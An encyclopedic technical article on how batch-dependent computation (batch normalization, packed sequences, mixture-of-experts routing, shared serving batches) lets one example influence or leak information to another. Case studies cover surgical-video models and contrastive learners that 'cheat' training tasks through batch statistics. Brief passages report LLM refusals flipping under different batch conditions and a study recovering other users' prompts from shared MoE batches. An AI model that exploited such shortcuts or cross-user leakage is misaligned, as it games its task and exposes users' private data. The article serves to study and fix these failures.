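# Cross-sample information leakage through batch-dependent computation in training and inference

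## How one example in a batch can affect another

Cross-sample information leakage occurs when a machine-learning model's output for one example carries usable information about other examples that the model processed at the same time. In both training and use, software usually groups examples (images, video frames, documents, users' requests) into a batch and sends the whole batch through the model in one pass. Several common components make the result for one example depend on the others in its batch, though most people who work with such models assume that batching only saves time and doesn't change the results.

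Models process examples in batches for different reasons in training and in use. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that lowers its error, and it has to estimate that direction, the gradient, from data. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) gives the standard reasons for using a batch to do this. The gradient over a batch estimates the gradient over the whole training set, and the estimate improves as the batch grows. Parallel hardware also processes a batch of m examples much faster than it performs m separate computations. When a finished language model answers requests, batching reduces memory traffic, because the chip has to read the model's weights at every step and one reading serves all the requests in that step (*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, 2026).

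Writing a model's output for an example x_i as f(x_i) assumes that the output depends only on x_i and the weights. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states as a goal that a sample alone should determine its output, regardless of which other samples share its batch. But the hardware computes f(x_i; B), where B is the batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the assumption checkable in *Detent*, a system for running language models. They call a request batch-invariant when F(x, …; B) = F(x, …; B′) bit for bit for all B and B′, with the prompt, random seed, weights and hardware set-up held fixed.

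Cross-sample influence occurs when two batches both contain x_i and the weights are the same, but the outputs for x_i differ. Holding the weights fixed excludes ordinary learning, in which each training example changes the weights and so changes how the model treats all later examples. Cross-sample leakage is influence that carries usable information about the other examples in the batch B, such as their labels, their place in time or their text. A person reading the outputs may use that information, or a later layer of the same network may use it because training has adjusted the layer's weights to do so.

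Rounding shows why influence and leakage need separate names. Computers round as they add, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the software that runs language models chooses the order partly by how many tokens (word pieces) the batch contains. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving program, and the model's answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They assume that each output depends mathematically only on its own input, so that only the rounding differs. The other requests influenced those 33 answers, but nobody reading the answers would learn from them what the other requests said.

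### Batch normalization

Most layers of a neural network process each example separately. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, a review of the technique's pitfalls, single out batch normalization (BN) as the operation that mixes information across the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy had introduced it to steady the scale of the numbers passing from layer to layer, and it worked very well: a leading image classifier of the time reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Take one feature, with values x_1, …, x_m across the batch. The layer computes

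μ_B = (1/m) Σ_j x_j

σ²_B = (1/m) Σ_j (x_j − μ_B)²

y_i = γ · (x_i − μ_B) / √(σ²_B + ε) + β

The network learns γ and β during training, and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The mean μ_B and variance σ²_B are the batch statistics, and every x_j in the batch affects y_i through them. In image networks, these statistics are also computed over all positions in the image.

With γ = 1, β = 0 and ε ignored, an example with the value 4 becomes 0 in a batch with 2 and 6, but about −1.22 in a batch with 8 and 12. A later layer that receives −1.22 instead of 0 gets a hint that the other values in the batch are high. That hint is useful only if those values are relevant to the task.

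Training can widen this channel. With x̂_i for the normalized value and ℓ for the training error, Ioffe and Szegedy derive the gradient

∂ℓ/∂x_i = (∂ℓ/∂x̂_i) / √(σ²_B + ε) + (∂ℓ/∂σ²_B) · 2(x_i − μ_B)/m + (∂ℓ/∂μ_B)/m

The gradient term that contains x̂_i passes through the example's own normalized value, while the terms that contain σ²_B and μ_B collect contributions from every example in the batch. The weights therefore change partly according to how the features of x_i helped or hurt predictions for the other examples, and gradient descent can shape both what one example contributes to the shared statistics and what another extracts from them. Omitting the σ²_B and μ_B terms is not a workable fix. Ioffe and Szegedy give the example of a layer that adds a bias and then subtracts the mean. If the gradient ignores the mean's dependence on the bias, the subtraction cancels each update, so the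 bias grows indefinitely while the error does not change. In their early experiments, such models blew up.

Ioffe and Szegedy wanted a trained network's output to depend only on its input. There may also be only one example at test time, and a mean over one value is useless. The layer therefore switches to population statistics, which are fixed means and variances estimated from the training data. Most software computes them during training as a running average of the batch statistics. With these constants in place of μ_B and σ²_B, BN is a fixed linear rescaling, so one example cannot affect another through it. Programmers call the two settings training mode (batch statistics) and evaluation mode (population statistics).

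The switch can go wrong in either position. A network may come to rely on its neighbours in training mode and then lose them in evaluation mode. Or a tester may leave the layer in training mode, in which case the prediction for one test image depends on the other test images. Wu and Johnson express the property as an inequality,

f([X_1, X_2]) ≠ [f(X_1), f(X_2)]

where X_1 and X_2 are two batches and the brackets join them: processing the batches together gives different results from processing them one after the other. They consider batch statistics at test time often illegitimate, since the model no longer makes an independent prediction for each sample.

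Other normalizers avoid the problem. Layer normalization, proposed by Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) in *Layer Normalization*, computes its mean and variance over the features of a single example and does exactly the same computation in training and testing. Group normalization splits the features of one example into groups and normalizes within each group. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, write that the most important drawback of batch normalization is that it "breaks the independence between training examples in the minibatch", and they report that this concern led to the use of other normalizers in language models.

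### Packed text, routed tokens and shared servers

Giving up BN did not make language models independent of the batch, because examples can meet in other places.

One example can affect another when both are packed into the same training sequence. Training software works with sequences of a fixed length, but documents vary in length, and filling the gaps with blank padding tokens is wasteful. Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*, counted 4.17 billion padding tokens among the 8.33 billion in a standard Wikipedia training set at a sequence length of 512 tokens. Sequence packing fills the gaps by joining several documents into one sequence. Attention is the operation by which a language model computes each token's representation as a weighted mixture over other tokens. Ordinary causal attention covers all earlier tokens in the sequence,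 and in a packed sequence some of those belong to an unrelated document, as *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. A separator token between the documents does not prevent this. Krell and colleagues prevent it with a mask that confines attention to one document at a time (intra-document masking), and they restart the position count at each document. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlashCP*, packing with such a mask is now widely adopted in large-scale, long-context training, including that of Meta's Llama 3.

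Causal attention also means that earlier text can influence later text, but not the reverse. *JevBench* (2026), a test suite for models that answer several questions about one situation, reports results for a model that reads all the questions in a request as a single sequence. Adding questions at the end never changed its earlier answers, but reversing the order of the questions left the answers unchanged in only 13% of tests. A question that appeared twice in a request often got a different answer the second time. Nineteen other models passed every test of this kind.

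Examples in a batch can also affect each other in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. An MoE layer replaces one large sub-network that handles every token with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the usual form. The router turns a token's representation x into a probability for each expert, p(x) = softmax(W_r x), where W_r is a learned matrix, and the layer outputs the sum of p_i(x) · E_i(x) over the k experts with the highest probability. This formula does not involve the rest of the batch, but other examples can affect the result when each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that tokens from different inputs then compete for that capacity, so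 the model is deterministic for a whole batch but no longer for a single sequence. Designs differ in whether tokens choose experts (token choice) or experts choose tokens (expert choice). Some, such as the one in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), combine token choice with "dropless" routing, which never drops a token.

Finally, examples can share a batch on a server that answers many users at once. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced the serving program vLLM, describes removing finished requests from the batch and adding new ones after each step, so that a new request waits for one step rather than for the whole batch to finish. This is called continuous batching, and *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) lists vLLM, Ollama and SGLang among the programs that use it by default. *LLM-Pilot*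 (2024) describes the server as keeping a single running batch of requests from various users. For each user, B is therefore a changing set of other people's requests that the user can neither choose nor see. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) warns that the same prompt, sent repeatedly, can therefore return different answers.

### Dependence that somebody wanted

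Some methods need the batch, such as contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to two versions of the same image and dissimilar ones to different images. The rest of the batch supplies the different images, so the training error for x_i depends on B by definition. Wu and Johnson describe the samples as acting as both inputs and labels. The representation of x_i should still come from x_i alone, and only the later comparison should involve the other samples. If the network contains BN layers, however, the representations themselves depend on B, and information about the right match can reach the network before the comparison and defeat its purpose.

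Unplanned dependence can also be helpful. Wu and Johnson trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that normalized over 2 to 1,024 images at a time. Error on new images was lowest between 32 and 128. They attribute this to randomly chosen neighbours adding noise to each example's features, which in moderation keeps the network from fitting its training images too closely. This influence involves no leakage, because random neighbours carry no information about the example.

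### Four outcomes

In the published cases, batch dependence has led to four different results.

Batch normalization can let a network solve its training task with information it shouldn't have. In *On the Pitfalls of Batch Normalization for End-to-End Video Learning*, Rivoir, Funke and Speidel (2022) studied models that use video of an operation to predict how long it will be until the surgeon uses a given instrument. Such a model should have access only to past frames. When a training batch contained successive frames of one video, batch normalization gave the model access to information from later frames, which the researchers call "cheating".

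A model's test score may rise because of which examples are batched together. Wu and Johnson repeated an experiment in which every training batch of 32 images held exactly two images from each of 16 classes. The classifier made good predictions when it used batch statistics and the test batches followed the same pattern. It showed severe overfitting on randomly drawn batches or when it used population statistics. The pattern was artificial, but the good score was a real measurement, and it gave little indication of how well the model could classify an image by itself.

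Batching can change an output without giving anyone information. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared prompts run alone with the same prompts in a batch of 50, and the model's top-ranked next token differed for 1.0% of them. Some changes matter more, such as when a model refuses a prompt under one batch condition and answers it under another. Kadadekar (2026) looked for these changes in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* and found that they are rare. Manual review of 63 candidate changes in safety and capability tests confirmed 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16% over the full set.

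Finally, a shared batch may disclose private information. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) starts from the observation that an MoE model's input is actually the whole batch. It shows that, under expert-choice routing, one user can recover another user's prompt when their requests share a batch.

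## Surgical video: a model that read the future from batch statistics

The surgical models that Rivoir and colleagues caught using later frames made a new forecast for every second of an operation. Such forecasts could help staff prepare instruments or help a robotic assistant time its actions. The task comes from an earlier paper by the same group, Rivoir, Bodenstedt and colleagues' *Rethinking Anticipation Tasks* (2020). For a video frame x and an instrument τ, the correct answer is

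r(x, τ) = min{t(x, τ), h}

where t is the true remaining time and h is a cap, which the later study sets at five minutes. If the scissors will appear in two minutes, the correct answer is 2. If they will appear in twenty minutes it is 5, and while they are visible it is 0. The cap spares the model from guessing about the distant future and lets it give a constant answer for most of the operation.

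The videos come from Cholec80, a public collection of 80 recorded gallbladder removals that last about 38 minutes on average. The models forecast the use of five instruments, each visible in only 1.8% to 6.2% of frames: the scissors, the clipper, the irrigator, the specimen bag and a bipolar instrument. They don't forecast the grasper and the hook, because these are in use almost constantly. Earlier events can help predict some of the five. Surgeons clip the cystic duct before they cut it, so the scissors will probably follow the clipper, and they often use the irrigator when there is bleeding. A model without access to leaked information about the future has to learn cues of this kind.

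In these networks, a convolutional network (CNN) extracts features from each frame, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, processes them in time order and makes a prediction at each frame. During training, all the frames of a clip go through the CNN as one batch, so any BN layers in the CNN make each frame's features depend on the other frames, including later ones. Without BN, no prediction could depend on a later frame, because the CNN would process each frame separately and the LSTM runs only forward in time.

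Rivoir and colleagues noticed the problem in 2020, when they trained on batches of 128 consecutive frames. Modern image networks such as ResNet did badly, and the researchers wrote that these networks "appeared to learn from future frames through batch statistics". The group instead used AlexNet, an older network without BN. The later study tests that suspicion.

### How a later frame reaches an earlier one

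Suppose one feature channel responds to scissors, and a clip has eight frames. Without scissors, the channel's values are 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalized values alternate between −1 and +1. If scissors appear in the last two frames and raise the channel to 10 in both, the mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation to about 3.57. The first six frames show the same pictures as before, but their normalized values now alternate between about −0.84 and −0.28, and the average of those values has fallen from 0 to −0.56.

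The LSTM receives these lowered values from the first frame of the clip. In training, a drop in the scissors channel regularly coincides with a short remaining time, so gradient descent strengthens this link. The CNN then only has to supply a channel that responds to scissors once they are in view. As Rivoir and colleagues put it, the model has to recognize the instrument and no longer has to anticipate it. Recognition is much easier and requires no knowledge of what a clipper or a bleeding vessel implies.

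The drop indicates that scissors appear somewhere in the clip, but not when, because a mean does not preserve the order of the values averaged. Even this crude signal helps a lot in a task where the instrument is absent from more than nine frames in ten and the main difficulty is predicting whether it will appear at all.

During a real operation, the later frames do not exist yet. The BN layers use population statistics, the drop never occurs, and the network has not learned the cues it would need instead.

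### A task that only a leak can solve

To show that BN can pass on information in this way, Rivoir and colleagues built a toy task in which each batch holds two inputs, each 0 or 1. For each input, the network must predict whether the other has the same value. One input's value gives no information about the other's, so a network that processes them separately can only guess.

Apply BN directly to the pair and ignore the small constant ε except where it prevents division by zero:

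| Pair | Batch mean | Batch variance | After BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1, +1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +1, −1 |

Equal pairs always give 0 and unequal pairs always give −1 and +1, so the next layers only need to check whether the value is zero to tell whether a pair is equal. When the pair is equal, BN erases the original input, because a 0 and a 1 both become 0.

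Population statistics, computed over many inputs, have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so a 0 becomes −1 and a 1 becomes +1 regardless of the partner. In training, those values occurred only in unequal pairs. The network should therefore always answer "not equal", and the trained models did. Networks without BN also failed.

Earlier evidence for such leaks, including Wu and Johnson's, was mostly indirect. A network with BN performed worse than it should have, and a leak was the likely reason. The toy task gives more direct evidence, because a network can succeed at it only by using the leak. It does not show that a large network will learn to do the same on real video, where the leaked signal is weaker and the network can also use legitimate cues.

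### Evidence from the operations

For that, Rivoir and colleagues ran trained models on the test videos with the BN layers left in training mode, cutting each video into clips as long as those used in training. They mostly used clips of 256 frames (4 minutes 16 seconds) because the effect was strongest when the clip was about as long as the five-minute forecast. To fit so many frames into memory, they froze the weights in the lower blocks of the CNN during training, but the BN layers in those blocks still used batch statistics.

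The predictions improved immediately whenever a batch contained a later use of the instrument. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the border between two clips falls at an arbitrary moment of the operation, so nothing in the image can explain a sudden improvement there. The effect was weaker but still visible when the model had trained on four clips at a time or on single clips of 64 frames.

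The error scores also suggest that the models used leaked information. With batch statistics, the BN model that relied most on the leak had a lower error than even the networks without BN. With population statistics, which are the only fair choice for a live forecast, it did badly. Across the set-ups compared, error with population statistics was higher where error with batch statistics was lower. This pattern would be expected if the shortcut had replaced real learning, but it comes from only a few set-ups and would be weak evidence without the jumps at the clip borders. A network may also do worse with population statistics simply because it was not trained with them.

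The researchers measure fair performance with a weighted error. They average the error separately over frames where the instrument is less than five minutes away and over all other frames, then take the mean of the two. Without this weighting, the second group would dominate, and a model could score well by always answering "five minutes". The table gives the results in seconds for ResNet-50 with ordinary BN, with BN locked to fixed statistics even during training ("frozen BN"), and with group normalization, and for ConvNeXt, a newer CNN that uses layer normalization.

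| Training batch | BN | Frozen BN | Group norm. | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole network trained** | | | | |
| 1 clip of 64 frames | 83.8 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 61.7 |
| 4 clips of 16 frames | 62.1 | – | – | – |
| **Lower CNN blocks frozen** | | | | |
| 1 clip of 256 frames | 88.0 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 62.3 |
| 2 clips of 256 frames | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| 4 clips of 256 frames | 66.5 | – | – | – |
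| 4 clips of 64 frames | 65.3 | – | – | – |

The two earlier methods in the comparison, the AlexNet model from 2020 and a system that trains its parts separately, scored 66.0 and 65.3. When each batch was a single clip, the BN network's error was more than 20 seconds higher than its frozen counterpart's. The BN network did about as well as a baseline in the 2020 paper by Rivoir and colleagues that forecasts each instrument from the times at which it usually appears, without using the video. That baseline's error was 1.41 minutes, or about 85 seconds, on a different split of the same 80 operations.

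Its result for 256-frame clips also varied widely across training runs, with a standard deviation of 16.6 seconds. Adding more clips to each batch reduced the error, but a gap between the fair and unfair scores remained even with four clips. Rivoir and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was still learning inferior features. They also caution that freezing itself may have reduced accuracy, because the network with group normalization, which cannot leak future frames through batch statistics, did no better than 67.0 once its lower blocks were frozen.

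### Why sixteen-second clips escaped

The BN network trained on four clips of 16 frames is the exception in the table. At 62.1 seconds, it matched the frozen version and came within half a second of ConvNeXt. The researchers say this is probably because 16 seconds is too short for effective cheating.

A rough calculation supports them. For frames less than 300 seconds before the instrument's next use, the chance that this use falls within the same clip is the clip length divided by 600. This assumes that all remaining times in that range are equally common and that clips start at random points. The chance is about 43% for a 256-frame clip, 11% for 64 frames and under 3% for 16. With 16-frame clips, the shortcut doesn't help on about 97% of the frames that need a forecast, so the network has to rely on something else. The other three clips in the batch also dilute any remaining signal.

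Training on short clips limits the LSTM to 16 seconds of context, but this hurt performance only slightly in this task. Rivoir and colleagues suggest that current forecasting models can't yet make full use of longer stretches of video.

### The other fault: frames that look alike

The same calculation makes it doubtful that the shortcut explains the 83.8 seconds for single 64-frame clips. If the shortcut helps with only about one relevant frame in nine, it is hard to see how it could damage the network so badly. Rivoir and colleagues describe a second fault of BN that occurs in the same batches and involves no leak.

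BN works well when each batch is a representative sample of the training data. In 64 consecutive seconds of one operation, the lighting, tissue and instruments hardly change, so the batch mean and variance describe one scene rather than the training data as a whole. During training, the network learns from features that BN has rescaled with each scene's own statistics. At test time, BN uses population statistics, which average over many scenes, so later layers receive values in ranges that did not occur in training. This can happen in any video task, even one where information about the future would not help.

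The researchers measured it in phase recognition, where the model identifies which of seven stages the operation is in. Later frames matter much less for this task because the model only has to identify the current stage. All the batches below contain 64 frames, and all the networks were trained end to end.

| Training batch | BN | Frozen BN | Group norm. | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 clips of 8 frames | 89.4% | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
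| 4 clips of 16 frames | 89.6% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| 2 clips of 32 frames | 88.2% | 89.4% | 88.9% | 88.6% |
| 1 clip of 64 frames | 59.7% | 89.6% | 89.3% | 89.5% |

BN was at least as accurate as the alternatives with several clips per batch, but with one clip it lost almost 30 percentage points, while the other three networks lost no accuracy. Rivoir and colleagues also report results outside surgery in the final version of the study, published in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2024. On 50Salads, a set of videos of people preparing food, a BN network trained on single clips in sequence reached 23.5% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for a network with group normalization.

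The poor forecasts from single-clip batches therefore probably have two causes, unrepresentative statistics and the leak, and the study does not measure how much each contributed. For 64-frame clips, the collapse in phase recognition suggests that unrepresentative statistics caused much of the error. The leak could account for more of the error with 256-frame clips.

Mixing clips from several operations makes the batch statistics more representative, and in phase recognition two clips were enough to restore most of the accuracy. But mixing only weakens the leak, because an instrument late in one clip still shifts the mean for the whole batch. Freezing the BN statistics removes both faults but made the networks sensitive to the learning rate. In phase recognition, several networks with frozen BN collapsed to 39.8% accuracy at learning rates that suited group normalization, and the researchers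 had to train them more slowly.

### Did batch normalization steer the field?

Most systems for analysing surgical video train the CNN and the temporal model separately. They first train the CNN on single frames in random order, then freeze it and train an LSTM or another temporal model on its output. Rivoir and colleagues suspect that BN is part of the reason. Random frames make good batches, so training in stages avoids both faults. They hypothesise that researchers who tried to train everything at once saw poor results without necessarily knowing why.

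They support it with a review of earlier systems. The first ones were trained end to end on sequences of several minutes and used old CNNs without BN. SV-RCNet (2017) combined a ResNet with an LSTM, but it trained on batches of 100 clips, each only ten frames long. CataNet (2021) trained in four stages and switched BN to fixed statistics for the one stage that trained the whole network together. That step appears in its public code, but its paper does not discuss it. The influential systems TeCNO and Trans-SVNet trained in two and three stages, respectively.

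This history is consistent with the hypothesis but does not establish it. The papers in the review rarely mention BN, and those that explain their choices give other reasons, such as efficiency or a fair comparison with earlier work. Training in stages is even more common in ordinary video research, where Rivoir and colleagues themselves consider computing requirements and the quality of pretrained CNNs as possible explanations.

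The experiments give stronger evidence that training in stages hurt performance, whatever led people to do it. A CNN trained only on single frames may discard a detail that matters only in combination with an earlier event, and the temporal model cannot recover it. On phase recognition, the best system trained in two stages reached 89.4%, while a plain ConvNeXt and LSTM trained together on sequential 64-frame clips reached 92.3%. Within the two-stage systems, using BN gave slightly better results than either BN-free CNN.

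Oh and Sun (2026) adopt the remedy in *SurgicalMamba*. They credit the study with showing that BN is the obstacle to training such systems end to end, and they build their phase-recognition model on a partly frozen ConvNeXt. Some systems are still trained in stages, including a 2025 competitor they describe that uses a two-stage pipeline with several image encoders.

For forecasting, *CoStoDet-DDPM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ConvNeXt and LSTM design and trains it on one 64-frame clip at a time, the arrangement in which the BN network failed. It adds a second branch that learns to reconstruct the labels from noise and is discarded after training. With a five-minute cap and more training videos than the original study used, the weighted error for instruments fell from 0.96 to 0.91 minutes, a drop of about 3 seconds.

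Forecasting remains difficult without the shortcut. When an instrument was at most 30 seconds away, Yang and colleagues found that the original BN-free design's predictions were off by 2.11 minutes on average and their own model's by 1.77 minutes. Both models also predicted use of the irrigator in an operation where the surgeon never needed it. According to *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026), methods for anticipating surgical events are still tested only on curated recordings, so a model that had learned the shortcut would have misled researchers before it reached an operating theatre.

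## Contrastive learning and object detection: training tasks solved through batch statistics

Researchers who train image networks without labels described a similar shortcut in 2019, three years before the surgical study appeared. Their networks used batch statistics to find the right answer in a matching task and learned little about the images.

Contrastive learning uses images that nobody has labelled. The training program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image, for example by cropping it at random and changing its colours. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, its representation. Given one view, it must then pick out the other view's representation from among those of many other images. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, describe this as looking up a query q in a dictionary that holds one right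 key k₊ and K wrong ones, the negatives. The training error is

−log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i/τ) ]

where the sum covers all K + 1 keys and τ is a constant. The error is low when q resembles k₊ and none of the other keys. Nobody needs the matching for its own sake. It is a pretext task, meant to make the network learn features that help with real tasks such as recognizing objects.

### How batch statistics give away the match

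MoCo (He et al.) takes its wrong keys from a queue of up to 65,536 representations from earlier batches. One network encodes the queries, and a slowly changing copy of it encodes the keys. Both contain BN. In the main experiments, each of eight GPUs processed 32 of the 256 images in a batch and computed its own batch statistics, as is common practice. If one GPU encodes both a query and its right key, it normalizes them with statistics from slightly different views of the same 32 images. The wrong keys were normalized with statistics from other images.

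Suppose one channel has the value 0 at some position in every image. With γ = 1 and β = 0, BN turns that 0 into −μ_B/σ_B, which depends only on which images are on the GPU. If the channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 over those images, the result is −0.5. For another set of images, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, it is −1.5. A query with the value −0.52 then probably belongs with the key that has −0.5, whatever the two images show. One channel would not be enough to identify a key among 65,536, but a real network has thousands of channels.

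Kaiming He and colleagues found that BN kept their network from learning good representations. The network's accuracy on the matching task soon passed 99.9%, while the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier they used to monitor the representations soon fell. They write that the model "appears to 'cheat' the pretext task and easily finds a low-loss ...", "possibly because" BN lets the samples in a batch communicate. In an appendix, they suggest that the statistics act as a "signature" of the group of images that contains the right key.

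Near-perfect matching with poor representations can have causes other than BN. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe another shortcut in the same kind of task. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and a colour histogram is enough to tell images apart. Stronger colour distortion and added blur raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the representations from 59.6% to 64.5%. The evidence against BN comes from experiments in which researchers changed only the grouping of the images.

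### Shuffling, pooling and replacing

He and colleagues kept BN but changed which images it normalizes together. They shuffle the images among the GPUs before the key network runs and restore their order afterwards, while the query network receives the images in their original order. BN therefore normalizes a query and its matching key using statistics from different sets of 32 images. The two sets still share about five images on average, so their statistics remain somewhat similar, but He and colleagues report that the cheating stopped and that the network could benefit from BN.

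In this setting, shuffling isolates the cause of the failure because it changes only the link between a query's statistics and those of its right key. The batch was already a random sample, so the 32 images on each GPU represent the training data equally well before and after the shuffle. The network, the BN layers and the training error also stay the same, so the link must have caused the failure. Further evidence comes from an older variant that stores keys for the whole dataset. There the right key also comes from an earlier batch, and the problem did not occur even without shuffling.

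Shuffling does not show what information the network used from the batch statistics. The overfitting also appeared in a variant that takes its wrong keys from the current batch, where a signature can only narrow the choice to the images on one GPU. The experiments do not establish whether the network used image content to find the match within that group or the statistics carried more than the group's identity.

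Chen and colleagues found the same problem in their method, SimCLR, and call it "local information leakage". Their default batch has 4,096 images, with two views of each, and each view's negatives are the 8,190 views of other images in the batch. They spread the batch over 32 to 128 processor cores, with both views of an image on the same core. They fix the leak by computing the mean and variance across all the cores. Samples still influence one another, since each output now depends on thousands of other views, but every view has the same μ_B and σ_B, so the model can no longer use these statistics to tell the right view from the wrong ones.

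Wu and Johnson point out that in a deep network, shuffling requires fewer exchanges between GPUs than pooling, but each exchange moves more data. Pooling is also easy to implement incorrectly. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, added a version in March 2019 that computed incorrect gradients until it was fixed in April 2020. Keras, another library, had a version that produced incorrect outputs from February to October 2020. When one of the two networks receives no gradient, as in MoCo, programmers can also replace batch statistics with running averages in that network.

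Replacing BN is the most direct solution, and Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) had already chosen it in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their method cuts an image into overlapping patches, encodes each patch separately and predicts the lower patches from those above. The network has to pick out the true patch from among patches taken from elsewhere. BN harmed their large models. They hypothesize that it made the patches depend on each other through the batch statistics, which let the network get around the limits on its input. Layer normalization raised accuracy by 2 percentage points.

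The same method has a version for speech, in which the network predicts later stretches of sound from earlier ones, and the effect there was more severe. *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) reports that training was unstable and could end in poor solutions because BN leaked information between past and future windows, which made the task trivial. This leak is similar to the one in the surgical video case. Replacing BN with a normalizer that does not share statistics across the sequence fixed the problem.

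### The dispute over BYOL

In 2020 DeepMind published Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL), a method without negatives. A network takes one view of an image and predicts the representation that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for the other view. The network could minimize the prediction error by giving the same output for every image. BYOL did not collapse in this way, and at first nobody could explain why.

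Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht proposed an answer in *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020), a blog post from the AI company Imbue. Their own version of BYOL had learned nothing, and they found that they had left BN out of the two small networks at the end: the projector, which produces the representation for the comparison, and the predictor. They then trained several variants for ten epochs (passes through the data) on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and measured how well a simple classifier could use what each had learned.

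| Normalization in projector and predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BN in both | 57.7% |
| BN in the projector only | 55.3% |
| BN in the predictor only | 48.0% |
| Layer normalization in both | 29.4% |
| None | 28.3% |
| Random baseline | 28.8% |

Layer normalization did not help, so Fetterman and Albrecht concluded that the benefit came from the other examples in the batch. They also measured the similarity between representations, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. Without BN, similarity was 0.9999 both for views of the same image and for views of different images, so the network had collapsed. With BN, it was 0.88 for the same image and 0.27 for different images.

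BN subtracts the batch mean, which removes what all the images have in common and leaves only their differences. In their account, the network therefore learns how each image differs from the average image, and the rest of the batch serves as a hidden set of negatives. BN also magnifies small differences, which makes a collapsed state hard to reach and hard to stay in. Their claim that BN makes collapse impossible is slightly too strong, because if all the values are identical, BN turns them all into zeros.

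Within months, BYOL's developers replied in *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (Richemond, Grill and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that BYOL stops learning when every BN layer is removed, but attributed this to poor initialization. Deep networks train badly if their activations start at the wrong scale, and BN corrects the scale. Poor initialization affects both BYOL's outputs and its targets, because its own early outputs serve as the targets.

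They tested this by running one batch through a network with BN and recording the mean μ and standard deviation σ at each layer. Then they removed the BN layers but kept their trainable scale and offset, which started at 1/σ and −μ/σ in most layers. The network began at the scale that BN would have given it, but it computed no batch statistics during training. In another version, they replaced BN with group normalization and standardized the weights. All four networks below are ResNet-50s trained for 1,000 epochs on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.28 million photographs.

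| BYOL version | Batch statistics in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BN | yes | 74.3% |
| No BN | no | 0.1% |
| No BN, corrected starting scale | no | 65.7% |
| Group normalization and standardized weights | no | 73.9% |

A network that computes no batch statistics cannot compare the images in a batch with each other. The 65.7% result therefore shows that BYOL can avoid collapse without a hidden contrast, and the 73.9% result shows that it can also perform well without one.

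In shorter runs by Richemond and colleagues, BYOL fell from 73.2% with BN to 0.1% with layer normalization throughout, while SimCLR fell only from 69.3% to 68.0%. The original argument was attractive because one would expect this result if BYOL had been getting its negatives from BN. But SimCLR, which has explicit negatives, also scored 0.1% when its network had no normalization at all, so a total failure need not mean that a contrast is missing.

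The reply does not rule out that BN supplies contrast when it is present, since a network may use information that it could do without. The gap of 0.4 points between the best two versions suggests that any benefit is small, but this is only a rough measure because the version with group normalization also used a different learning rate and other settings. The two sides also disagreed less than the titles suggest. Imbue had reported, after hearing from BYOL's developers, that a different optimizer or a penalty on large weights allowed some learning without BN, though with worse results and only after careful tuning.

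### Two images from every class

Contrastive tasks are prone to this shortcut because the right answer is in the batch. Ordinary classification can have the same weakness if the batches follow a pattern. *Batch Renormalization* (Ioffe, 2017) introduced the experiment that Wu and Johnson repeated, in which every batch of 32 contains two images from each of 16 classes. Each image therefore always has a partner from its own class, compared with only about 3% of the time in a random batch of 32 from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The partner's features shift the batch statistics towards their shared class.

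Ioffe's classifier reached 78.3% accuracy on new images after training on random batches, but only 67% after training on batches that contained pairs. The classifier trained on pairs reached only 72.8% on its own training images when it classified them individually. Its accuracy rose to 76.5% when Ioffe tested it with batch statistics on batches that also contained pairs.

That rise alone could mean only that a network trained with batch statistics works better with them. In Wu and Johnson's version, this can't be the full explanation, because their classifier also did badly with batch statistics on random batches.

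Ioffe tried two remedies. Splitting each batch into halves, with one image of every pair in each, raised accuracy to 77.4%. The other remedy, batch renormalization, corrects the normalized value during training:

x̂ = ((x − μ_B)/σ_B) · r + d, with r = σ_B/σ and d = (μ_B − μ)/σ

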